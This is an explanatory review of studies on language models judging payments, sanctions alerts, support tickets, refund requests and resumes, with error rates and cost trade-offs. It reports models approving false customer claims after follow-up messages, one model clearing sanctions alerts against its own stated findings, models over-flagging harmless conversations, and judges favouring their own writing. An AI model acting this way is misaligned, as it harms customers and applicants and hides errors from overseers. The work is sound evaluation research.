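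To check whether the content of the history mattered, the researchers replaced it with another customer's. Among customers with at least three earlier payments, the model blocked 4.5% of payments with the correct history and 60.6% with the wrong one. It was evidently comparing each payment with that person's habits, so a company that merged two customers' records by mistake could start blocking both customers' payments.

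The full system adds a weekly learning step. A language model analyzes frauds that the system missed and proposes rules, such as one that combines a high amount with a certain account feature. Ordinary software tests the rules against past outcomes and activates only those with enough support. The replay held back each week's outcomes for two more weeks because customers take time to dispute a payment.

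The full system's sensitivity was 8.1 points higher than that of a CatBoost model retrained every month (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 14.4). The full system's precision was 0.3 points higher, which is compatible with no difference (−4.7 to 5.1). But it blocked 6.08% of payments and CatBoost only 5%, and blocking more payments tends to catch more fraud. When both blocked exactly 982 payments, the gain in sensitivity shrank to 3.7 points and was no longer statistically significant (−2.8 to 10.4). The evidence therefore suggests that the full system performs about as well as a regularly retrained tree model. An earlier classifier had already approved every payment in the test, which may favour a method that uses different evidence.

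Letting a model write its own lessons into the prompt without testing them against outcomes worked much worse. At a threshold of 4 on a five-level risk scale, this version blocked 14.8% of payments with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 32.2% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 41.4% with GPT-5.4. Raising the threshold to 5 cut GPT-5.4's share to 12.1%, and there was no setting between the two.

Newer models did not solve the problem either. With the customer's history but without the learning step, Claude Sonnet 5 did far worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both precision and sensitivity. Its precision was 11.9 points lower than CatBoost's, and its sensitivity was 17.2 points lower.

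### Similar past cases in the prompt

Retrieving examples takes fewer resources than training a model to give it local knowledge. In December 2025, another team reported testing this method on four public fraud datasets. Their software first kept only the most informative fields of each payment. It then found the most similar past payments and added them to the prompt with their outcomes. The model returned a risk score from 1 to 5.

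The table compares GPT-OSS-120B with and without this help. Each cell gives precision first and sensitivity second.

| Dataset | Model alone | With similar cases | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCF, anonymised card payments | 1% / 64% | 33% / 64% | 92% / 86% |
| CCFRAUD, simulated card payments | 8% / 77% | 63% / 46% | 32% / 92% |
| IEEE-CIS, real online payments | 3% / 8% | 64% / 68% | 67% / 82% |
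| PaySim, simulated transfers | under 1% / 100% | 15% / 85% | 55% / 92% |

Precision rose on every dataset. The gain was most useful on IEEE-CIS, where the model came close to XGBoost. In one example from that dataset, a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave a fraudulent $12 payment a score of 2 because the amount was low and the email provider was reputable. When given similar payments, most of them fraudulent, it raised the score to 4.

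Some of this improvement comes from copying the majority label among the retrieved cases. PaySim's test set had only 13 frauds. For 11 of them, all the retrieved cases were fraudulent, and for the other two, all were legitimate. Three models given these cases each found 11 of the 13 frauds (85%), so the retrieval step had in effect already determined the result. An honest customer whose payment resembles several past frauds could be flagged for the same reason, whatever else the record contains.

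### Fraud in conversations

Language models might do better on written scams, where the evidence is already text. *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations with LLM-Assisted Judgment* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2025) compared ten models with simple text classifiers. The paper first appeared in May 2025, but the comparison with recent models comes from its version of 30 October 2026.

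The conversations were synthetic, and in the malicious ones someone tried to extract personal information. The conventional system combined classifiers that rely mainly on word frequency. The researchers trained it on 400 labelled conversations, then tested all the systems on 1,000 others, half of them malicious. The false positive rates below were calculated from the published precision and sensitivity.

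| System | Sensitivity | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined text classifiers | 96.4% | 83.8% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.0% | 69.5% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95.2% | 65.8% | 49% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 97.4% | 63.9% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.8% | 63.6% | 57% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 69.0% | 75.0% | 23% |

Most of the language models found nearly all the malicious conversations but also flagged about half of the harmless ones. Şenol and colleagues suggest that the models apply a broad definition of suspicious behaviour and so flag reasonable requests for information, while the classifiers learned how human labellers separated malicious conversations from harmless ones.

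The comparison favours the classifiers in two ways. All the conversations came from the same generator, so the classifiers may have learned its typical wording. The best version also used the unlabelled text of the test conversations to weight each word. A classifier without access to that text had 74.4% precision and 99.0% sensitivity, still a better combination than most of the language models achieved. On the 400 labelled conversations, where the researchers trained the classifiers on some and tested them on the rest, no language model differed significantly from the combined classifiers.

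Neither approach would be precise enough for ordinary customer messages. If 1% of conversations were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, about 5% of the classifiers' flags and 2% of GPT-6 Sol's would be correct.

### What a false flag costs

A false positive on a card payment usually means a declined purchase and a call to the bank, and the merchant may lose the sale. A false money-laundering alert can hold up a transfer or restrict an account while staff investigate, which is more serious for someone who needs the money for rent or wages.

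Precision determines how large the benefit of a correct flag must be to outweigh these costs. If *p* is the precision, *L* the average loss that a correct flag prevents and *C* the average cost of a false one, flagging does more good than harm when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *L* ÷ *C* > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

At 10% precision, roughly that of the general-purpose models on real card orders, flagging is worthwhile only if preventing one fraud outweighs the harm of nine false flags. That threshold falls to about 2.2 false flags at the trained Qwen3-8B's 31.2% precision and rises to about 800 at the 0.12% precision in the laundering test.

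Researchers disagree about how to weigh the two errors. Lin and colleagues treat them as equally harmful and use F1 as the main measure, while Chen and colleagues describe them as unequally harmful and argue for a strict limit on false alarms. Neither paper measured how much money, time or account access customers lose when they are wrongly flagged. Nitarach and colleagues mention the burden on legitimate customers and conclude that their results do not support using language models alone.

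### Unknown differences between groups

None of these experiments reports false positive rates by race, nationality, gender or age, so they do not show whether the judges flag honest customers in some groups more often than in others.

It is an open question whether models that judge payments give weight to group-linked fields that predict nothing, but there are reasons to check. Models did this in Wu and Xiao's medical experiments, and the orders that Lin and colleagues gave their models contained names, addresses and sometimes the registered person's age range. Migrants who send money abroad, or people who share an address with many others, may also have payment patterns that look unusual to a general-purpose model.

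A paired audit of names would miss differences that arise from addresses or spending habits. To find those, a bank would have to compare false positive rates between groups of customers. Detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 12% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 3,800 honest payments per group. The test set of real card orders had 4,520 honest payments in total, too few for such a comparison even if it had recorded each customer's group.

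## Clearing sanctions alerts about customers

Governments publish sanctions lists of people and organisations that banks are forbidden to serve and whose money they must freeze. Banks must check whether their customers are on these lists, which they do by searching for the customers' names. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, calls this customer screening and distinguishes it from transaction screening, which looks for listed parties in individual payments.

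### Two stages and two unequal errors

Customer screening usually has two stages. Software first compares the customer's name with every name on the sanctions lists. Because spellings vary, it uses fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two pieces of text are, and it raises an alert if the score is high enough. A first-level reviewer then compares details such as dates of birth and either clears the alert or escalates it to a specialist.

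Most alerts are false because many people share a name with someone on a list. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 11,846 watchlist hits at the payment service TikTok Pay. Only 156 of them, or 1.3%, concerned the person on the list. Human reviewers took about 12 minutes per case, which comes to about 15 hours for each true match.

Wrongly escalating an alert delays an innocent customer and takes some of a specialist's time, but wrongly clearing one lets a sanctioned person move money and puts the bank in breach of the law. *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), a notice from the UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), describes a case in which both the search and the human review failed. In February 2023 a sanctioned person opened an account with Bank of Scotland, using a passport that spelled the name slightly differently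 from the UK list. The search raised no sanctions alert. A separate check for politicians and other prominent people led a human reviewer to the customer's sanctions record, but the reviewer mistakenly concluded that the UK had lifted the sanctions. The bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383 before it restricted the account. It paid a penalty of £160,000, which would have been twice as high if its parent company had not reported the breach.

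In an early test of a language model as the reviewer, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did poorly on the TikTok Pay cases, with a sensitivity of 70.5% and a specificity of 65.4%. It missed 46 of the 156 true matches and wrongly matched about 4,000 innocent users. A match usually prevents a user from opening an account. When He and colleagues let the system send compliance staff up to 1,000 questions, sensitivity rose to 89.1% and specificity to 80.3%. Part of that gain may come from staff deciding the hard cases themselves.

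### Matching the names of organisations

In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025), of the US Federal Reserve Board, tested whether language models could match names better than fuzzy matching does. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists and compared each with four others.

| Type of pair | Compared with "Mellat Insurance Company" | Correct answer |
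|---|---|---|
| Identical | Mellat Insurance Company | Match |
| Close match | Mellat Ins. Co. | Match |
| Close non-match | Mellot Insurance Corp. | No match |
| Clear non-match | A randomly chosen other name | No match |

GPT-4o helped write the close variants, and the researchers reviewed them. Eight other models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Mistral Large, then scored each of the 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100. Averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95, the four larger models made 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy matcher and found 11% more of the true matches. The four smaller models made 80% fewer false positives and found as many true matches as the larger ones.

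These results do not cover people's names. Allen and Hatfield left them out because the US lists contain many phonetic transliterations, which approximate the sound of a name in another alphabet. The organisations they used came from ten countries that use the Latin alphabet, whereas the most common original languages on the lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi.

Some of the correct answers are also debatable. "Mellot" differs from "Mellat" by one letter, and a clerk could easily mistype one as the other. The Bank of Scotland customer's passport differed from the sanctions list in similarly small ways. A cautious bank might therefore want to see some of the alerts the models removed. It could not easily get them back by lowering the threshold, because most of the models' scores were close to 0 or 100.

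Language models are also slow. Fuzzy matching took about 7 milliseconds for 400 comparisons, while the larger models took an average of three minutes. Allen and Hatfield therefore built a cascade, which sends only uncertain pairs to a model:

1. If the two strings are identical, the software returns 100.
2. Otherwise it calculates a fuzzy score. Below 45 it returns 0, and above 98 it returns 100.
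3. It sends the remaining pairs to the language model, which returns its own score.

The cascade cut the larger models' time by 45% with almost no change in accuracy. Half of the test pairs were identical or unrelated, which probably explains most of this saving. In a real search nearly all pairs are unrelated, so the saving should be much larger. The accuracy result is less certain, because the researchers chose the limits of 45 and 98 after looking at screening results. A true match that scores below 45 never reaches the model.

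### Applying a bank's written policy

In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) gave open-weight language models the first-level reviewer's task, using people's names. Huyut chose open-weight models because Turkish rules make it hard for banks to send customer data abroad.

Huyut combined the UK and EU lists into a watchlist of 7,103 entries and created 12,200 synthetic customers. Of these, 1,200 were listed people, whose names were written as on the list, as an alias, in a different order, with typing errors or in a Turkish spelling. Their dates of birth matched the list in half the cases and differed slightly in the other half. The 11,000 innocent customers included people who shared a listed person's name but were born at least five years earlier or later, people who shared a listed person's date of birth but had a different, similar-looking family name, and a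 general population.

A fuzzy search of these customers raised 5,823 alerts. Huyut then added a search using embeddings, which represent each name as a list of numbers so that similar names lie close together. This brought the total to 7,383 alerts.

The models judged each alert separately under a 291-word policy. It allowed them to clear an alert only if the customer's date of birth conflicted with every listed date, or if the customer's name differed from every listed name and alias. Under the policy, a swapped day and month, a year off by one or one wrong digit in the day did not count as a conflict, and a different spelling, transliteration or word order did not make a name different.

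For comparison, a simple program applied the date part of the policy exactly. It could not judge names, so it escalated every alert without a date conflict. The table gives the results for alerts from the fuzzy search alone. The third column leaves out a group of faulty test cases.

| Reviewer | Listed people wrongly cleared | Without faulty cases | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 screened |
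|---|---|---|---|
| None, every alert escalated | 0% | 0% | 135.5 |
| Date rule | 1.8% | 0% | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.9% | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 2.2% | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.6 |

These models cleared most of the false alerts, unlike the models that flagged almost every transfer in the money-laundering test. They did better than the date rule mainly on customers who shared a listed person's date of birth but had a different family name. Tolerating small date errors was essential, because a stricter rule that escalated only exact date matches cleared about half of the listed people and cleared no more innocent customers.

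### The faulty cases

Before the main run, Huyut had registered a safety test with a fixed margin. A model would pass if it missed at most 2 percentage points more listed people than the date rule, allowing for chance. More exactly, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for

model's miss rate − date rule's miss rate

had to be below 2 points. All three models passed, with upper ends between 0.8 and 1.7.

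But the date rule should not have missed anyone, because no listed person was supposed to have a conflicting date. Huyut traced the rule's misses to the program that created the small date errors. When changing one digit of the day gave an unusable result, the program used 18 instead. A person listed as born on the 30th could therefore appear as a customer born on the 18th, which the policy treats as a conflict.

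An error in the answer key affected 21 listed people. The date rule cleared those who triggered an alert, in line with the policy, but the key counted each clearance as a miss. The models escalated nearly all of them, against the policy, and the key counted those escalations as correct. The error made the rule look about as unsafe as the models.

Without these cases, the date rule missed nobody and all three models failed the test.

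| Model | Extra misses compared with the date rule | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.9 points | 1.2 to 2.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 2.2 points | 1.4 to 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.6 points | 0.9 to 2.5 |

All three intervals are above zero, so the models cleared more listed people than the rule. The intervals also include the 2-point margin, so the true difference could be smaller or larger than that margin. Huyut made this correction after seeing the results, which usually weakens an analysis, but here the original answer key was plainly wrong.

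How much a miss rate of about 2% matters depends on how rare listed people are and what a miss costs. Suppose 10,000 customers trigger alerts and 130 of them are on the list, about the same share as at TikTok Pay. With the corrected error rates, the date rule would escalate about 1,780 innocent customers and miss nobody. Gemma 4 31B would escalate about 40 and miss two listed people. A bank should prefer the rule if it considers one miss worse than about 870 unnecessary second-level reviews. If each miss cost £160,000, as in the Bank of Scotland case, the rule would be better if a review cost less than about £185. A real bank's figures could differ a lot, because Huyut deliberately included many innocent customers with similar names.

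### Why the models cleared listed people

Each model had its own main reason for missing people. The table leaves out the faulty cases and covers 1,097 listed people.

| Model | Missed | Said the dates conflicted | Said the names were different | Cleared despite finding no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 11 | 0 |

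DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, although the policy said they were not. Gemma 4 31B mostly made mistakes on names, treating reordered or mistyped versions as different names. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next usually judged both the name and the date correctly but cleared the alert anyway, so someone who read only its reasoning would not find the error.

Many of these errors are easy to prevent. The models described the dates correctly in 98.3% to 98.5% of alerts, but ordinary software can compare dates without any mistakes. Software can also check whether a model's decision follows from its own findings. If both checks worked perfectly, only the misses caused by name judgments would remain, with 3 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 1 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and 11 for Gemma 4 31B. Huyut recommends combining models with software checks of this kind but did not test the combination.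 Huyut also advises human reviewers to sample the alerts that a model clears, because listed people get through when an alert is wrongly cleared. From July 2027, an EU rule will require human intervention in some of these decisions.

### Listed people who raise no alert

The fuzzy name search raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed people, while each model wrongly cleared between 17 and 25. The first row below covers 600 people and each of the others covers 200.

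| How the customer's name appeared | Found by fuzzy search | Found with embeddings added |
|---|---|---|
| As listed, as an alias, or reordered or shortened (three groups) | 100% | 100% |
| With typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish romanisation of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% | 74% |

In Turkish, "Abd al-Rahman" typically becomes "Abdurrahman". Embeddings helped more with Cyrillic names, probably because the list often includes the original Cyrillic. The fuzzy search missed 31% of Arabic-origin names, so even a perfect reviewer could not have caught them. After the Bank of Scotland case, OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) advised firms to ask whether their screening can handle such spelling variants.

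The models had an advantage on the extra alerts from embeddings. The date rule cleared alerts with low fuzzy scores, including some for listed people whom only the embeddings had found. The models escalated many of these, but they also wrongly cleared other listed people. Excluding the faulty cases, neither approach clearly escalated more listed people.

A bank can find more name variants by lowering the search threshold, but this also produces more false alerts. The extra alerts would probably fall most heavily on people whose names appear often on the lists, such as those with common Arabic names. Neither Huyut nor Allen and Hatfield compared false alerts across ethnic or national groups.

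### Errors on real records

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) allows a check on these findings with 755,540 pairs of real records from OpenSanctions, a public database that combines sanctions lists with registers of politicians and companies. The database's staff had decided whether the records in each pair described the same person, company or ship. One pair describes two men called Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed people. Their identity numbers and fathers' names differ, but the database's conventional matcher gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

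The next table gives results for the matcher and five language models from 2024 and 2025 on samples of these pairs. The results are calculated from the published figures.

| Matcher | True matches missed | Different entities wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional matcher | 0.6% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.3% | 6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 3% |
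| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 3% |

The results resemble Huyut's in that the language models produced far fewer false matches than the conventional matcher but missed somewhat more true ones. Claude Opus 4.5 missed many more. Small differences in the first column may be due to chance, as GPT-5.2 Pro's figure is based on about eight missed pairs. Smith and colleagues' main measure, F1, hides the trade-off. Claude Opus 4.5 has an F1 of 95.5% and the conventional matcher 91.3%, although the matcher misses far fewer true matches. A bank that fears missing a sanctions target more than raising a false alert could reasonably prefer the matcher.

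The miss rates would probably be higher on the decisions a reviewer faces, because software matched a third of the pairs automatically. For example, when staff merge two records of a politician, the software also merges the records of the offices the politician held. If both models got all of these automatic matches right, GPT-4o would miss about 1.6% of the matches that staff judged themselves, and Claude Opus 4.5 would miss about 14%.

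The kinds of error also match. Smith and colleagues report that language models mainly failed when a name appeared in different scripts, such as Latin and Arabic, and when dates or identity numbers differed slightly. They do not say how often each error occurred. The prompt may have encouraged the date errors, because it included an instruction to look for contradictory evidence and gave "different dates" as an example. Huyut's policy gave the opposite instruction, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still made the same mistake, so clearer instructions may not be enough. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* mentions a similar failure, in which models treated a defence minister and a later prime minister as possibly different people.

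In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the problem with scripts by asking models whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belonged to the same person, with no other details. With prompts in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, recognised 35.1% of true matches when the names were in Latin letters but only 8.5% when they were in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. It almost never matched two different people in either script.

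Much of the gap came from a badly placed threshold. The model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" still separated most true matches from false ones, but it answered "yes" too rarely. When the researchers added a fixed amount to the "yes" score, the share of matches it recognised in Devanagari rose from 5.8% to 80.8% on 120 held-out pairs, after averaging over several versions of the question. The share of pairs of different people that it wrongly matched rose from 0.8% to 5.0%. A bank that runs an open-weight model can make this adjustment because it can see the scores, but it would need known matches in each script to find the right amount.

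## Support tickets, customer requests and text written to persuade

An LLM judge can sort a customer's message by topic, rank its urgency, or approve or deny the request. A ticket in the wrong queue usually causes a delay, a wrong priority can leave an urgent problem waiting, and a wrong denial can cost the customer money. Published evidence is much stronger on sorting than on ranking urgency or deciding requests. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) reviews research on complaints to US financial companies and notes that earlier studies of language models sorted the complaints into categories but did not predict whether customers got money back.

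### Sorting tickets by topic

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) used a public set of 47,837 requests from employees to their company's IT help desk, each in one of eight categories, such as Access, Hardware or HR Support. The table shows results on the same 1,000 tickets, with the better of two prompts for each language model.

| System | What it had to learn from | Accuracy |
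|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, a small model trained for the task | 33,486 labelled tickets | 87.9% |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 33,486 labelled tickets | 84.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 examples | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24 examples | 45.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 examples | 44.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Category names only | 37.8% |

The language models did only slightly better than a program that always chose the largest category, which would be right on about 28% of tickets. The comparison is unequal because the prompts never defined the categories. Llama 3 8B sent a request for a "visual studio professional license" to Hardware when the correct answer was Access. A new employee might also guess wrong, since the category names don't show where software licences belong. The tested models are also small or old, so a current model given category definitions could do much better.

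The language models often put short, vague tickets in Miscellaneous, and they sometimes chose a category based on a single word, such as "access" in a request about equipment for an event. The logistic regression's most common mistake was labeling HR Support tickets as Hardware.

The models' own confidence was little help in finding the errors. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o mini reported 100% confidence on every ticket. Gupta assumed that a wrong queue costs five times as much as asking a person to sort the ticket. If *p* is the probability that the model is right, automatic sorting is then worthwhile when

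(1 − *p*) × 5 ≤ 1, or *p* ≥ 80%

Gupta used tickets with known answers to convert each model's stated confidence into a realistic probability. In seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt, no ticket reached a probability of 80%, so a person would have to sort them all. The logistic regression could sort 70.5% of tickets automatically with 95% accuracy. A company with thousands of labelled tickets therefore has good reason to try a conventional classifier first.

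### Ranking urgency

Urgency is harder to judge than topic because it depends on a company's priorities as well as on the text. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that choose between fixed options, tests both tasks. The larger models it tested assigned messages to queues almost perfectly, but simple keyword rules were also 99% accurate because the messages contained words that indicated the right queue. The models differed much more when they had to apply a written priority rule. The hosted model was never off by more than one priority level, but it overrated the priority of requests that neither reported blocked work nor involved money.

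*Learning to Prioritize IT Tickets* (2025) trained a model on past tickets instead of prompting a general-purpose one. The model predicted a ticket's impact with 98.3% accuracy and its urgency with 76.5%. The impact figure overstates the model's performance because the impact levels were very unequal in size. Most urgency errors were between neighbouring levels, and the rarest level had too few tickets for a reliable result. The paper describes the urgency labels as noisy and subjective, so some urgency errors may be reasonable disagreements.

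There is little public evidence on how well LLMs judge urgency, especially for current general-purpose models reading real customer messages. The emergency triage experiments are more detailed, but hospital staff and help desks use very different criteria.

### Approving or denying a request

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* provides the best available result on approvals. It used constructed refund, warranty and claim requests under nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, Best Buy and Apple. The researchers chose requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. For 39 of them, three people agreed on an answer after discussion, and GPT-6.1 Sol matched that answer in 94.9% of its decisions. These requests were close calls for DeepSeek but not necessarily for Sol, and most had no answer that followed directly from the policy.

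The main experiment added three near-copies of each request to the prompt as past cases and changed only their recorded decisions. Switching those decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals of the new request by 39 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23 for GPT-6 Luna and 11 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 and the two larger GPT-6.1 models showed no such increase. Instructing DeepSeek not to rely on past decisions reduced its shift only from 39 points to 29. If a model follows recorded decisions, one employee's mistake could therefore affect later customers.

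The facts of past cases had the opposite effect. In one example, an Airbnb guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the request in three of six runs when the prompt included no past cases. It approved the request in none of six runs when the prompt also described three much worse stays, such as one with no running water, and in all six when it described three weak complaints. The prompt left out the decisions in these past cases. The comparison evidently changed how serious the problem seemed.

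This contrast also affected the strongest models. When search software added similar cases with correct decisions, agreement with the human answers fell by about 20 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 15 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Giving a judge a company's accurate records may therefore not make it more accurate, although the past cases in this test resembled the new request far more closely than most real records would.

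### Writing style, dialect and names

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested whether the way a customer describes a problem changes the judge's decision, using 1,000 real complaints from the database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest different ages, places, levels of education and social classes, and were told to keep every fact. The judge then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a monetary one.

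The judges were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option. On average, styles that suggested older, college-educated or wealthier writers got slightly better results, but every gap in the share of complaints awarded money was below 0.5 percentage points. In a larger pool of 3,000 complaints, GPT-4o mini's gap between high-status and low-status writing was 0.84 percentage points. That is still small, but it means the low-status style received about 8% fewer payments.

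Individual complaints varied more than these averages suggest.

| Judge | Pairs of versions with different decisions about money | Complaints where at least one of 36 versions differed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

Style does not explain all of this variation. When Priest gave GPT-4o mini identical texts again, about 3% of its decisions changed. The rewrites also altered some facts. In a sample of rewrites, Claude Opus 5.5 found an important change in 3.3% and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, but excluding the rewrites that either model had flagged barely reduced GPT-4o mini's disagreements.

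Differences in vocabulary, grammar, formality and politeness explained more of GPT-4o mini's education gap than differences in what the complaints alleged did. These features changed together, so the study can't isolate the effect of politeness. All three judges responded far more strongly to relevant facts, such as a documented bank error, than to style. Nobody had determined which complaints deserved money, so the study can show that decisions were unequal and inconsistent but not how accurate they were.

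Rewriting every complaint in the same plain, polite style nearly removed GPT-4o mini's gaps by education and social class, but it reversed Jev's gaps by age and education. It did not make either judge clearly more consistent. A company would have to test this remedy on its own model before using it.

The evidence on dialect and names is thinner. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, gave more low-quality answers to questions in minority dialects of English, and that typing errors made this worse. The audit did not cover refund decisions. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) changes names, gender and directness in call transcripts, but the judge there scores the employee, not the customer. Priest's styles are a model's imitation of how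 groups write, so they are weak evidence about people who write in a second language.

### The follow-up effect

Customers can also make claims that the company's records don't support. Yao and colleagues tested how LLM judges handle such claims, using 130 of the requests they had constructed. Each request fails exactly one criterion, so the correct decision is always to deny it.

In one case, a customer claimed insurance for a stand mixer and 12 plates, and the fact sheet recorded no proof of ownership. Claude Haiku 5.5 denied the claim. The customer then replied that a receipt was attached, although nothing was. Haiku approved the claim because "the customer has now supplied a store receipt". When the same message was the first note on a new copy of the claim, Haiku denied the claim and wrote that the receipt was unverified.

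The researchers put the same claims in several positions. The figures below are wrong approvals as a percentage of the requests that the model denied when they came with only a neutral note. "Reasoning" means the model works through the case before answering.

| Model | Only note in a new request | Second note in the same request | Separate message after "Noted." | Reply to a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
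| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 39.2% | 52.4% | 74.5% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reasoning | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 19.6% | 46.4% | 62.1% | 36.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8.6% | 18.5% | 28.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, reasoning | 3.0% | 7.8% | 13.8% | 22.4% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | 36.2% | 43.6% | 43.1% | 80.3% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini, reasoning | 46.7% | 51.4% | 94.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

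The fairest comparison is between the two middle columns. In both, the customer sends a neutral note and the false claim, but in one the claim comes in a separate message, after a scripted reply of "Noted." Excluding GPT-6.1-Sol, which approved nothing, the separate message led to more approvals in six of seven rows, by 5 to 43 points. The researchers call this the follow-up effect. When they repeated the comparison, the gap reappeared clearly for DeepSeek with and without reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna, and Seed-2.0-Mini with reasoning. The result for Claude Haiku 5.5 was no longer statistically significant.

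### What causes the effect

The effect occurred even without a denial, so it can't be explained only by models giving way when customers dispute a decision. A scripted reply promising to consider more information led to at least as many wrong approvals as an actual denial. Mentioning an earlier denial in a new request made little difference, except with Seed-2.0-Mini.

The labels could also have contributed to the gap, since one message was labeled a "reply" and the other an "additional note". With identical labels, a gap of 21 points remained for DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning, and a gap of 41 points for Seed-2.0-Mini with reasoning. For the other models, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

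The cause seems to differ between models. Without reasoning, DeepSeek treated a separate message like a second note unless the scripted reply came between them. Seed-2.0-Mini with reasoning showed most of its gap even without that reply.

A model may treat a later message as newer than the fact sheet, which would make "none on file" look out of date. The researchers tested this by adding a line saying the company had rechecked its records and found no change. With that line, the gap remained significant only for Seed-2.0-Mini with reasoning, at 35.5 points. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the line also made models stricter with new requests. GPT-5.6-Luna's rate of wrongly approving them fell from 19.6% to 1.3%.

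Arguments, emotional appeals and insults that added no new facts had little effect, raising wrong approvals by at most 3.1 points compared with a neutral note. A false claim that a supervisor had already approved the request also had little effect on most models, but it raised Seed-2.0-Mini's approvals from 9.5% to 42.1% when reasoning was on. Reasoning made this model easier to deceive, although it protected some others.

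### What an instruction can and can't fix

Yao and colleagues then told the models that everything a customer writes is unverified and that only the fact sheet counts. This cut the approval rate for replies to a denial to 5.2% or less for DeepSeek, GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Seed-2.0-Mini still approved 58.7% of them without reasoning and 40.7% with it.

A scripted promise to consider more information made the instruction less reliable and can evidently undo much of its protection. After that promise, DeepSeek without reasoning approved 45.3% of the false claims.

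Stricter instructions can also make a model reject more honest customers. When the fact sheet confirmed the missing item, Claude Haiku 5.5 without reasoning approved 86.2% of requests without the stricter instruction and 76.7% with it. It is safer for staff or software to check new evidence and add it to the fact sheet before the model decides again.

These rates probably overstate the danger at a well-run company. Each request lacked one fact needed for approval, and the judge could only approve or deny it, whereas an employee could ask to see the receipt. GPT-6.1-Sol's perfect record also calls for some caution, because the model had helped select the test cases and was tested on each one only once per condition. Still, a company that tests its judge only on first messages would miss the problem.

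### Résumés written by models

Job applicants increasingly use language models to improve their applications, and the employer's judge may prefer the result. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this with 2,245 human-written résumés from before such tools were common. A model wrote a new summary for each résumé from the rest of its contents. The same model then compared the new summary with the human-written one and chose the stronger.

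The researchers measured the preference as a difference in probability:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own version) − P(judge picks the other version)

After adjustment for length, tone and other features of the text, the five larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, picked their own summaries over human ones by a margin of 67 to 82 percentage points. A margin of 82 points means that the judge picks its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. All these models date from 2024, so the exact figures are out of date.

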